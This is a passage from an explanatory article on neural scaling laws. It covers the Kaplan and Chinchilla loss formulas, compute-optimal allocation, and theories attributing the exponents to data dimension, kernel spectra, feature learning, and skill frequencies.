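# Neural scaling laws: why they hold, where they may end, and how scale changes what models learn

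## What a neural scaling law says

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to the number of its adjustable parameters, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. As these grow, the error falls along a power law. The curve is so regular that developers can fit it on small models and estimate how well a far larger model will do before they train it. Researchers have measured such laws for image classifiers, speech recognisers and translation systems, but the best-known ones concern large language models, and much of the theory is about those. Researchers still dispute why the curves are power laws and what determines their slopes.

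### Loss, parameters, tokens, computation

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, L, measures how well the model predicts text that was not in the training data. It is the average of −ln p over all positions in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and its unit is the nat per token.

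A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. A model with a loss of L is as uncertain as someone guessing among e^L equally likely options, so a loss of 1.94 corresponds to about seven options per token.

The resources are the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D), and the training computation (C), which is counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). When training makes one pass over the data, C is about 6ND. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

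### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

A quantity y follows a power law in x when y = k·x^(−α), where k is a coefficient and α is an exponent. Multiplying x by ten then multiplies y by 10^(−α), whatever the starting value of x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k − α·log x, which is the equation of a straight line. A power law therefore appears as a downward-sloping line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal factors. The exponent α determines how steep the line is, and the coefficient k determines its height.

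In the long run, the exponent matters more than the coefficient. With α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in x cuts y to a tenth. With α = 0.05, the same increase cuts y by only about a fifth, and halving y requires a millionfold increase. Language models often have small exponents, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a large increase in computation may reduce loss only modestly. An invention that lowers the coefficient gives a one-off gain, because it moves the line on a log-log plot down without changing its slope.

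A pure power law approaches zero, but the loss of a language model cannot. After the words "She was born in", many continuations are possible, and no amount of training reveals which town the writer had in mind. The formula therefore needs a constant, L = E + k·x^(−α), where E is the irreducible loss and L − E is the reducible loss. Only the reducible loss forms a straight line on logarithmic axes, while the total loss bends and levels off at E. The bend is easy to miss over a short range, but Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that a fit without the constant can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

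### How researchers found the laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) published the first broad survey of these curves, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They took leading models from translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition and trained them on successively larger portions of the data, each about twice the size of the last. For each portion, they searched for the model size that did best. They found power laws in all four domains, but the exponents were surprisingly small. Existing learning theory mostly predicted 0.5 or 1, while the measured values usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35. Word-level language models had the lowest exponent, 0.0656.

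Changing the architecture barely affected that number. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text one token after another, and two quite different kinds gave almost exactly the same exponent. Deepening one of them from two layers to four worsened its loss by about 1.5 percent but did not change the exponent. The exponent does depend on the measure of error, as well as on the task. On the same image task, it was 0.309 when the model's first guess had to be right and 0.488 when the right answer could be anywhere among its first five.

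About two years later a group mostly at OpenAI did the same for transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and varied all three resources. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Their three laws each describe a case in which one resource is the bottleneck:

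L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

Here N_c is about 8.8 × 10^13 parameters, D_c about 5.4 × 10^13 tokens and C_c about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations). These constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The third law assumes the best model size for each compute budget and training that uses compute efficiently. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. The trends held over six orders of magnitude in N, eight in C and a little over two in D. At a fixed N, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

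These formulas have no E. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in their data, although they knew it had to come and estimated the scale at which their laws must break down. They concluded that, to get the lowest loss as compute grows, N should grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about five times as large, trained on not quite twice the data. Several developers built models along these lines. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

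Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found a different allocation, in which parameters and data grow roughly in step. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of a compute budget in three ways. First, they took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of computation. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and estimated which model size gave the lowest loss for each. Third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses. In these three estimates, the best number of parameters, N, grows as computation raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range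 of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their result and that of Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the adjustments shrinks during training. Kaplan's group had used one schedule length for all runs, so the losses they read off partway through a run were higher than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have given. This made training on less data look less effective than it is. Later re-analyses put more weight on how one counts the parameters.

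### The Chinchilla formula

The formula from the third method has become the standard way to write a scaling law for language models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found that these values fit the reconstructed data poorly, but they remain the usual reference. E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities of text. The second term is the extra loss of the best possible transformer with N parameters compared with that ideal. The third is the further loss in a real training run, which takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample.

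Splitting the loss into these three parts requires no assumptions, because adding and subtracting the loss of the best N-parameter model leaves the total unchanged. The mathematical form of the parts does require assumptions. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the third part depends only on D and is the same for small and large models, arguing that the convergence rate of the training method should not depend on the number of parameters. They also borrowed the power-law form from known results. For simple two-layer networks, the second part should fall as N^(−1/2), and the best guaranteed rate for training methods of this kind is D^(−1/2). Both fitted exponents are smaller than one half, so these results motivate the power-law form but do not predict the exponents correctly.

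Much of the gap between Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.34 can come from the constant E. With unlimited data, the last term of the Chinchilla formula vanishes. Going from 100 million parameters to 1 billion then lowers the total loss from 2.46 to 2.04, as a pure power law with an exponent of 0.08 would. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion lowers it to 1.85, for an apparent exponent of 0.04. A researcher who fitted only the first range, without a constant, would report an exponent close to Kaplan's. The two groups also used different text and counted parameters differently, so this example illustrates the effect but doesn't fully reconcile their results.

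### Ten times the parameters and ten times the data

Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying both numbers by ten multiplies the computation by a hundred. The loss terms are in nats per token.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, 6ND | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
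| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Parameter term, A/N^0.34 | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Data term, B/D^0.28 | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.124 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Using a hundred times the computation halves the reducible loss, but the total loss falls by only 6 percent because most of it is irreducible. The model's uncertainty about each token drops from the equivalent of 6.9 equally likely options to 6.1, with a floor of 5.4. The progress looks large or small depending on which row one reads, and the formula does not show how a drop in nats translates into abilities. Kaplan and colleagues had already cautioned that smooth improvement in the loss may hide apparently qualitative changes in what a model can do.

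The table also shows how a shortage of one resource limits the gain from adding the other. With 1.4 trillion tokens and an unlimited number of parameters, the loss would fall no lower than 1.69 + 0.163, or about 1.85, which is worse than the loss after a tenfold increase in both parameters and tokens. The last digits are uncertain, because both columns describe models larger than any in the fit, the second by a factor of more than forty in parameters, and because Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curvature in their data that the formula does not capture.

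### The compute-optimal exponent

The formula has exponents for N and D but none for C. To obtain one, suppose that a developer has a fixed budget C and splits it in the best way. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also settles D, which is C/(6N). The reducible loss is then a function of N alone:

A·N^(−α_N) + B·(6N/C)^α_D

A larger N shrinks the first term and, by leaving fewer tokens, raises the second. At the minimum the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

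α_N·A/N^α_N = α_D·B/D^α_D

so the parameter term and the data term stay in a fixed proportion to each other at every budget. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving, one finds that the best N grows as C^(α_D/(α_N+α_D)) and the best D as C^(α_N/(α_N+α_D)). Put either of these back into its own term of the loss, and the result is the same power of C. The reducible loss therefore falls as C^(−α_C), with

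α_C = α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D)

Chinchilla's values give 0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or about 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the computation, in line with the hundredfold example above. The result is equivalent to 1/α_C = 1/α_N + 1/α_D, so α_C is always smaller than both α_N and α_D. Even an architecture with a very large α_N would leave α_C just under 0.28, because the data term would remain.

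The balance condition also explains why Kaplan and colleagues recommended growing parameters faster than data, even though α_D was the larger exponent. The two terms have to shrink together, and the term with the smaller exponent shrinks less when its resource grows by a given factor, so that resource has to grow faster. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the recommendation seems at first to contradict the exponents, because a given factor of extra data lowers the loss by more than the same factor of extra parameters. Kaplan and colleagues got their figure of 0.73 from a fit to their measurements. A longer version of this calculation, with the number of training steps and the amount of text per step in place of D, predicted 0.71.

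Chinchilla's data term is about twice its parameter term, somewhat more than the balance condition allows. According to the formula, the best model for Gopher's compute budget has 40 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla 70 billion, which is closer to the answer from their other two methods.

### Two regimes

Exponents from different studies or theories often differ because they describe different situations. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) introduced names for these situations that the field still uses.

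In the resolution-limited regime, one resource grows while the others are ample, and the growing resource lets the network fit finer detail in the data. For example, a network with as many parameters as it needs might learn the height of the ground across a square map from D surveyed points. It must interpolate between the points, and its error depends on the distance to the nearest one. On a map this distance shrinks as D^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many points. If the height depended on ten coordinates instead of two, the distance would shrink as D^(−1/10), and halving it would take about a thousand times as many points. The exponent in this regime comes from the data, and in experiments it usually lies between 0 and 1.

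In the variance-limited regime, one resource grows while another stays fixed, and the loss approaches a floor that the fixed one sets. Barkeshli and colleagues analyse a case simple enough to work out by hand, a table that lists, for every word, how often each other word comes next. The entries come from counting word pairs in D tokens of text. The table's size is fixed, so more text only makes the entries more accurate. Each entry has a random error that shrinks as 1/√D. Because the loss is at its minimum when the entries are exactly right, small errors raise it in proportion to their square, so the excess loss shrinks as 1/D. The floor is the uncertainty that remains about the next word given only the previous one. On real text, it is well above the irreducible loss.

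Bahri and colleagues argue that the exponent of 1 in this example appears whenever the network has a smooth limit as the growing resource becomes infinite, regardless of the language or the words. They measured exponents close to 1 on several architectures and datasets. When the growing resource is network size, the excess loss falls as 1/width. In a deep network, the number of parameters N grows as the square of the width, so the exponent in terms of N is one half.

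*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that both kinds of exponent are present at once in linear models, so a given model does not belong to just one regime. If parameters are the bottleneck, adding parameters lowers the loss with the exponent that depends on the data, while adding tokens only reduces a 1/D-type correction. If data is the bottleneck, the roles of parameters and tokens swap.

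If N is fixed and D grows without limit, the excess over the floor falls as D^(−0.28) in the Chinchilla formula, whereas the argument from a smooth limit gives 1/D. Kaplan and colleagues chose the form of their joint formula, L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D, so that the excess would fall as 1/D at large D, though they admitted that the theoretical support for this choice was weak. Later researchers mostly adopted the Chinchilla form, which is easier to interpret. Both forms fit the loss tolerably over the measured range, so we can't determine from the fit which is right at the extremes.

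### What a theory would have to supply

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) observed that most theories address the resolution-limited or the variance-limited regime, but that developers who follow the compute-optimal recipe raise N and D together, a case that neither definition covers. Their list of gaps suggests three requirements for a complete theory of scaling.

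An explanation of the law would have to show why it is a power law rather than an exponential or some other curve that flattens out. The evidence for a power law is decent but not overwhelming. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how error falls with data, criticized studies of deep networks for rarely including statistical tests or trying other curves, and called the power law only a good candidate. Barkeshli and colleagues did test an exponential, and in their experiments a power law in D fitted with 50 to 100 times less squared error. That result rules out the exponential but not other curves that bend slowly.

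A complete theory would also have to predict the exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, or at least identify what in the text or the network they depend on. Anwar and colleagues ask whether the data alone limits the exponents. This matters in practice because, if it does, no future architecture will scale better than the data permits, but otherwise one might. Several theories derive exponents from simple models, but *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is still unclear how these theories carry over to real language models.

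The remaining item is the range over which a scaling law holds. Even a straight line over six factors of ten doesn't show where the trend will end. Anwar and colleagues cite a strict rule from outside machine learning that a power-law fit is scientifically trustworthy only if it extrapolates over at least two factors of ten. They also ask whether some abilities can't be reached by any amount of scaling, and how a network's internal representations change as it grows. The following sections describe later research on these gaps, starting with the view that the exponents come from the geometry of the data.

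## The view that exponents reflect the dimension and spectrum of the data

The oldest theories of scaling laws attribute the exponents to the data. On this view, a network approximates a fixed function, more parameters or examples let it approximate that function more finely, and the structure of the data determines how much this helps. Liu and Gore (2026) reject this view in *Neural Scaling Universality* but call it the mainstream one. Some proponents describe the structure of the data by a number of dimensions and others by a list of numbers called a spectrum, and the two descriptions are closely related.

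### Cutting a function into pieces

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but photographs of one cup on a turntable differ only in the angle of the cup, so they lie on a curve in the 3,072-dimensional space of possible images. Mathematicians call such a curve, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, a manifold. Its intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that trained networks map their inputs onto a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the raw data, and that a larger network divides this manifold into smaller regions.

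Their derivation starts with a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. They divide the cube into N = s^(−d) smaller cubes of side s, and the model assigns one constant value to each. Within a small cube, the true function differs from that constant by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s², which is N^(−2/d). If the model can fit a linear function in each small cube instead of a constant, only the curvature of the true function causes an error. The difference is then proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴, which is N^(−4/d).

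Many networks do compute functions made of flat, tilted pieces, because they are built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a network with N parameters can adjust about N pieces independently. This gives

α_N ≈ 4/d

The cross-entropy loss leads to the same exponent, because small errors in the predicted probabilities also raise it in proportion to their square.

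If the formula is right, language models have small exponents because text varies in many independent ways, and different architectures have similar exponents because they learn much the same manifold. Sharma and Kaplan also use the formula to explain why the power laws extend so far. They think it reasonable to expect smooth improvement while s changes by a factor of about two. Halving s takes 2^d times as many parameters, so when d is large, the smooth improvement would extend over an enormous range of N.

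The same arithmetic, however, raises a doubt about the derivation, which assumes that the pieces are small when it estimates the error from curvature. With d = 53, a model with 10^11 parameters has s = 0.62, so it hasn't even cut each direction in half. The estimate may still give the right exponent for pieces this large, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

Sharma and Kaplan call the theory conjectural. They expect α_N to be at least 4/d, and close to 4/d for typical functions. A function with a simple structure can be easier to learn than its dimension would imply. If it is a sum of functions that each have their own inputs, a network can learn them in parallel, and the largest of their dimensions, rather than the total, determines the exponent.

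### Measuring the dimension

Testing the formula requires measuring d without using the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan recorded the activations in a trained network's last hidden layer for thousands of inputs and computed the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, the second neighbour is typically only slightly farther away than the first, so they could estimate d from the distribution of these ratios. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d beyond that.

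The formula worked well on artificial tasks. Sharma and Kaplan generated functions of 2 to 19 inputs with random "teacher" networks, trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them, and found that 4/α_N closely matched the measured dimension. Two less obvious predictions also held. When they added a function of three inputs to a separate function of six, the exponent was determined by the six-input function. When they replaced the squared error with other powers p of the error, the exponent changed as 2p/d.

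Natural data gave weaker support. For small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 4/α_N matched d well, although even the smallest networks overfitted somewhat, which makes the exponent harder to measure. The power laws on three other image datasets were less clear. For language, the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan found a dimension of at least 90 in the activations of the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

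They considered the exponent of 0.076 consistent with the theory because it is above the lower bound of 4/90, or 0.044. This test is weak because almost any plausible exponent would pass it. The activations within one passage of 1,024 tokens had a dimension of only about 7, so a single number may not describe the manifold of text.

Chinchilla's α_N of 0.34 widens the gap between the predicted and measured dimensions. It implies a dimension of about 12, less than a quarter of the value from Kaplan's exponent, while the measured dimension is 90 or more. Chinchilla's exponent is the fairer one to use, because the derivation concerns the reducible loss and Kaplan's formula has no constant for the irreducible part. Sharma and Kaplan suggested explanations for the smaller gap that Kaplan's exponent gives, such as special structure in the data or a scrambling of several manifolds inside the transformer,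 and these could apply here too. But so far the formula has not predicted a language model's exponent from a measured dimension.

Bahri and colleagues extended the argument from parameters to data. If a network interpolates linearly between training examples, its error grows as the fourth power of the distance to the nearest example. That distance shrinks as D^(−1/d), so α_D should also be about 4/d. Experiments with teacher networks agreed closely with this prediction, but the relationship was again less clear on standard image datasets.

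Two of their other experiments support the broader idea that the exponent depends mainly on the inputs. They regrouped the 100 classes of an image dataset into fewer, broader ones, and α_D did not visibly change. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed α_D a great deal. However, the exponent also rose with the network's width up to a critical width, so architecture had some influence.

### Kernels and their eigenvalues

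The spectral account comes from the study of kernel methods, an older and simpler kind of machine learning. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. For example, it might decrease with the distance between two images. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input by adding up that input's similarities to all the training inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Training chooses the weights to fit the known answers and leaves the kernel fixed.

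This is relevant to neural networks because an extremely wide network, with suitably chosen starting weights, learns exactly as kernel regression does. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a small training step on one input would change the network's output on another.

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, applied two common kernels to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and to CIFAR-10. The error fell as D^(−0.4) on MNIST and D^(−0.1) on CIFAR-10. Both kernels gave essentially the same exponents, and it made little difference whether the task was to predict a number or a class. To explain such numbers, one can split the kernel into parts:

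K(x, x′) = λ_1·φ_1(x)·φ_1(x′) + λ_2·φ_2(x)·φ_2(x′) + …

Each φ_k is a fixed function of the input, called an eigenfunction or mode, and λ_k is its eigenvalue. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is the spectrum. For inputs on a circle, the modes are waves, and for typical kernels the low-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues. Any function one might want to learn is a weighted sum of modes.

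In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) worked out how quickly kernel regression learns each mode. Apart from a factor common to all modes, D examples multiply the error in mode k by

1/(1 + λ_k/κ)²

where κ is a threshold that falls as D grows. Modes with eigenvalues well above κ are almost fully learned, and those far below it are almost untouched. If the spectrum is a power law and the regression fits the training data exactly, solving their equation for κ puts the threshold close to the D-th eigenvalue. As a rule of thumb, D examples are enough to learn the first D modes.

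The power law in the loss follows from this. Suppose that the eigenvalues λ_k are proportional to k^(−(1+a)) and that the target function gives all modes random weights of similar size. Each unlearned mode then contributes an error proportional to its eigenvalue, so the total error from these modes is proportional to the sum of k^(−(1+a)) over all k greater than D, which is close to D^(−a)/a. With a = 0.28, for example, ten times as many examples cut this error roughly in half.

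Bahri and colleagues applied the same reasoning to parameters. With unlimited data, a model with N features can at best capture the first N modes, so its loss falls as N^(−a). In this setting, α_N = α_D = a. The two exponents measured for language models are similar but not equal.

Smoothness connects the spectral account to the dimension of the data. In d dimensions, the number of waves with a frequency below f grows as f^d, so the n-th wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d). If a kernel has t continuous derivatives, its wave of frequency f has a strength of at most about f^(−(d+t)), so its n-th wave has a strength of at most about n^(−(1+t/d)). A kernel that reaches this limit has a = t/d, which is inversely proportional to the dimension, as in the manifold argument. The spectral account is more general because it applies to any power-law spectrum, whether or not the spectrum comes from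 a smooth manifold.

Spigler and colleagues used a similar relationship to show that the pixel count can't be the right dimension. With 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, an exponent of 0.4 would require a target function with more than 150 continuous derivatives, which is implausible. They then measured how fast the distance between neighbouring images shrinks as the dataset grows, and found effective dimensions of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. With 15 dimensions, an exponent of 0.4 requires only about three derivatives.

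They also ran the test that the manifold formula has not passed for language. From the kernel's modes and the weights of the true labels on them, they predicted exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, close to the measured 0.4 and 0.1. This is good evidence for the theory of kernels. It is less certain that the theory also describes neural networks, because the best networks for classifying ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, have exponents of 0.3 to 0.5, and the choice of dataset probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

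These theories concern averages over many inputs. Kaplun and colleagues found that performance on single examples need not improve steadily, which seems to conflict with the idea of ever finer approximation. The spectral account can accommodate this finding. The prediction for one image is a sum of modes, some positive and some negative at that image, and learning one more mode correctly can push the sum away from the right answer until later modes compensate. The theory requires only the average error to fall, so it doesn't predict when a model will get a particular example right, which users often care about more than the average.

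### Limited parameters and limited data

The arguments so far let either N or D grow while the other is unlimited. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a model in which both are finite. They first computed how much real data varies along each of its principal directions, using CIFAR-10 and Wikipedia text in the form of GPT-2's input vectors. The variances followed a power law from about the tenth direction on, over a few orders of magnitude. No gap separated a few important directions from a remainder of noise, so a model can always gain a little by capturing more directions.

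Raw data has a limited number of directions (3,072 for CIFAR-10), and the power law stops at that number. Maloney and colleagues found that a random linear transformation into a larger space does not extend the power law, but that applying rectified linear units after the transformation does. The number of useful features then grows until it reaches the smaller of N and D. They suggest that extending the power law this way is an essential contribution of nonlinear networks to scaling.

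Their solvable model has these properties by construction. Each data point is a list of M random hidden variables, and the variance of the k-th is proportional to k^(−(1+a)). The correct answer is a random weighted sum of all M. The learner sees only N random mixtures of the hidden variables and fits a weighted sum of these mixtures to D examples, with a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. When M is much larger than N and D, simulations of the loss closely follow

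L = L_0·(1/N + 1/D)^a

where L_0 is a constant. (If N or D exceeds M, the power law breaks off.) This is the joint formula of Kaplan and colleagues with both exponents set to a. When D is much larger than N, it is approximately L_0·N^(−a)·(1 + a·N/D), so the excess over the floor set by N falls as 1/D, just as the variance-limited regime requires.

For a fixed product ND, the sum 1/N + 1/D is smallest when N and D are equal. Parameters and data should therefore grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models. Maloney and colleagues explain that each additional example allows the model to learn about one more hidden variable, which it needs one more parameter to represent.

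They sum up the mechanism as "power-law in, power-law out", and in their model, data without a power-law spectrum give no scaling law. Liu and Gore argue that a power law in the loss can also arise from data that contain none. The spectral account assumes a power law in the data and does not explain why images and text should have such spectra.

### Training time and computation

Maloney and colleagues solve the regression exactly, as if training had gone on forever, so their model doesn't account for compute. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), from Bordelon's group, adds compute by following a random-feature model through training. If the model trains for t steps, with new examples at every step, then D is proportional to t and the error in mode k shrinks as e^(−λ_k·t), with t in suitable units. By step t, the model has learned the modes with λ_k·t > 1, which are roughly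 the first t^(1/(1+a)).

If the first k modes are known, the remaining error is proportional to k^(−α_N), because a model with k features would be left with the same error. Replacing k with t^(1/(1+a)) gives a loss of t^(−β), where

β = α_N/(1+a)

When the target draws equally on all modes, α_N is a and β is a/(1+a), which is smaller than a. A single pass over the data thus extracts less from it than an exact solution would. This suggests that repeated passes could help, and *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) analyses whether they do. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (2024) also derives data-dependent laws from a linear model.

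The best split of a compute budget C again comes from balancing the two terms, N^(−α_N) and t^(−β), while holding the product of N and t fixed. The best N grows as C^(1/(2+a)) and the best t as C^((1+a)/(2+a)). *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* therefore emphasizes that training time should grow faster than model size. Kaplan and colleagues recommended growing model size faster, and Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing both at about the same rate.

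Two further error terms complicate this picture. One comes from the randomness of a finite set of features and the other from the randomness of the examples in each step, and both fade during training. Paquette and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, mapped out which terms matter for which combinations of spectrum and target, and called the resulting regions phases. When the variances have a finite sum, as in the models above, three of them are relevant:

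| Task | Condition | Terms that set the best allocation | α_C with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | β < 1 | training time, model size | α_N/(2+a) |
| Easy | 1 < β < 2 − 1/(1+a) | training time, random features | α_N/(α_N+1) |
| Very easy | β > 2 − 1/(1+a) | random features, random examples | 1 − 1/(2(1+a)) |

For very easy tasks, the compute exponent depends only on the spectrum, not on the target. Paquette and colleagues also identified a sub-phase in which the best number of parameters grows as the square root of computation, regardless of the spectrum and the target. An equal split like Chinchilla's can therefore arise in such models for more than one reason, so observing it reveals little about the data.

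### What feature learning changes

All these models keep their features fixed, while real networks change theirs during training. Maloney and colleagues concluded from their results that feature learning is probably not essential for scaling laws to exist. But networks that learn features improved faster on real data than the fixed-feature theory predicted, which is evidence that feature learning affects the exponents.

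*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) therefore presents a solvable model, a two-layer linear network, in which training adjusts both the output weights and the features they act on. The learned features must remain combinations of the N initial ones, because otherwise even a tiny model could fit the target perfectly. A separate parameter controls how fast the features change, and setting it to zero recovers the fixed-feature model.

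The outcome depends on whether the task is hard (β below 1, as in the table). For a hard task, the weights needed to express the target exactly have an infinite sum of squares, so the output weights keep growing as training approaches the target. Each training step changes the features in proportion to these weights, so the features keep growing too. For easier tasks, the weights settle at finite values and the features stop changing.

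The new exponent for hard tasks follows from a consistency argument. Call it χ, so that the loss falls as t^(−χ). Bordelon and colleagues show that the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ). A larger kernel speeds up the learning of every mode, so by step t the model has got as far as fixed features would have got by step t·t^(1−χ), or t^(2−χ). Putting this longer time into the old law gives a loss of t^(−β(2−χ)). The two expressions for the loss agree only if χ = β(2 − χ), which means

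χ = 2β/(1 + β)

For very hard tasks, with β close to zero, this almost doubles the exponent. The gain disappears at β = 1. For β above 1, feature learning lowers the coefficient but does not change the exponent. Feature learning never improves α_N in this model, because N features can capture at most N modes however the network rescales them.

Chinchilla's exponents give a sense of the size of the effect. Assume that the target draws equally on all modes, so that a equals α_N, and take α_N = 0.34 from the Chinchilla fit. The theory then yields the other exponents:

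| | Fixed features | Learned features | Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_N | 0.34 (assumed) | 0.34 (assumed) | 0.34 |
| α_D | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Best N grows as | C^0.43 | C^0.54 | C^0.45 |
| α_C | 0.145 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

The table illustrates what the theory implies and shouldn't count as evidence for it. The values in the fixed-feature column are close to the measured ones, but Liu and Gore report that the replication of the Chinchilla fit gave an α_D of 0.37, which is closer to the value for learned features. The uncertainty in the measured exponent is about as large as the difference between the theories. The assumption about the target is also untested for language.

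Bordelon and colleagues tested the new exponent on nonlinear networks. They trained four-layer networks to reproduce functions on a circle, varying the strength of each wave to make the task harder or easier, and the predicted exponents were very accurate on both sides of β = 1. The prediction also held well for networks trained on about a million artificial MNIST-style digits. On an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, the loss followed the predicted power law at first but later fell faster. They suspect an additional effect in nonlinear networks that their model omits. Learned features that are not combinations of the initial ones would be an obvious candidate.

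Spectra measured on real image datasets suggest that such tasks are usually hard in this sense. If so, fixed-feature theories systematically understate the exponents of real networks. The correction still depends only on the initial kernel and the target, so it amends the view that the data determines the exponents without overturning it. The architecture also matters, because it determines the initial kernel. Bordelon and colleagues changed β for the same target function by changing the network's activation function.

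None of this has been shown for language models. The solvable models use squared error and plain gradient descent, while language models use cross-entropy and optimizers that adapt the step size for each parameter. The choice of loss matters little for the manifold argument, because cross-entropy behaves like squared error when the predictions are nearly right. It matters more for the models that follow training step by step, because a language model starts far from the right probabilities and the form of the loss affects how fast it approaches them. *Beyond Scaling Curves*, which examines the tangent kernel of networks as they grow, calls the contribution of learning dynamics to scaling opaque.

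Research on fixed features also continues. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) studies how training proceeds when the spectrum follows a power law. Enoch (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, applies the method to the simplest kind of language model, which predicts each token from only the token before it.

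## The view that exponents reflect many separate skills of unequal frequency

In the spectral account, each prediction is a sum of many modes. A rival account divides the task into facts and skills, most of which matter for only a small share of predictions. In this account, a model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns common skills before rare ones. The loss falls as a power law because the frequencies of the skills also follow a power law.

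### A learner that only memorises

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner whose error falls with a small exponent. The error of a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically falls as D^(−1/2) or D^(−1), so he conjectured that the smaller measured exponents require data of unbounded complexity. His learner faces an endless list of items, such as words to classify, each with one correct answer. It stores every item it meets with its answer, so it is right on items it has seen before and fails on new ones.

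If item k comes up with probability p_k, the chance that D examples all miss it is (1 − p_k)^D. The learner errs when the next example is an item it has missed, so its expected error is the sum of

p_k·(1 − p_k)^D

over all items. Suppose that the probabilities follow a power law, with p_k proportional to k^(−z) and z greater than 1. Items with p_k well above 1/D have almost certainly appeared, and items well below it almost certainly haven't. The boundary lies where k^(−z) is about 1/D, which means at k ≈ D^(1/z). The error is roughly the total probability of the items beyond that point. As in the spectral account, the sum of such terms from n onwards is proportional to n^(−(z−1)), so with n = D^(1/z) the error is proportional to

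D^(−(z−1)/z)

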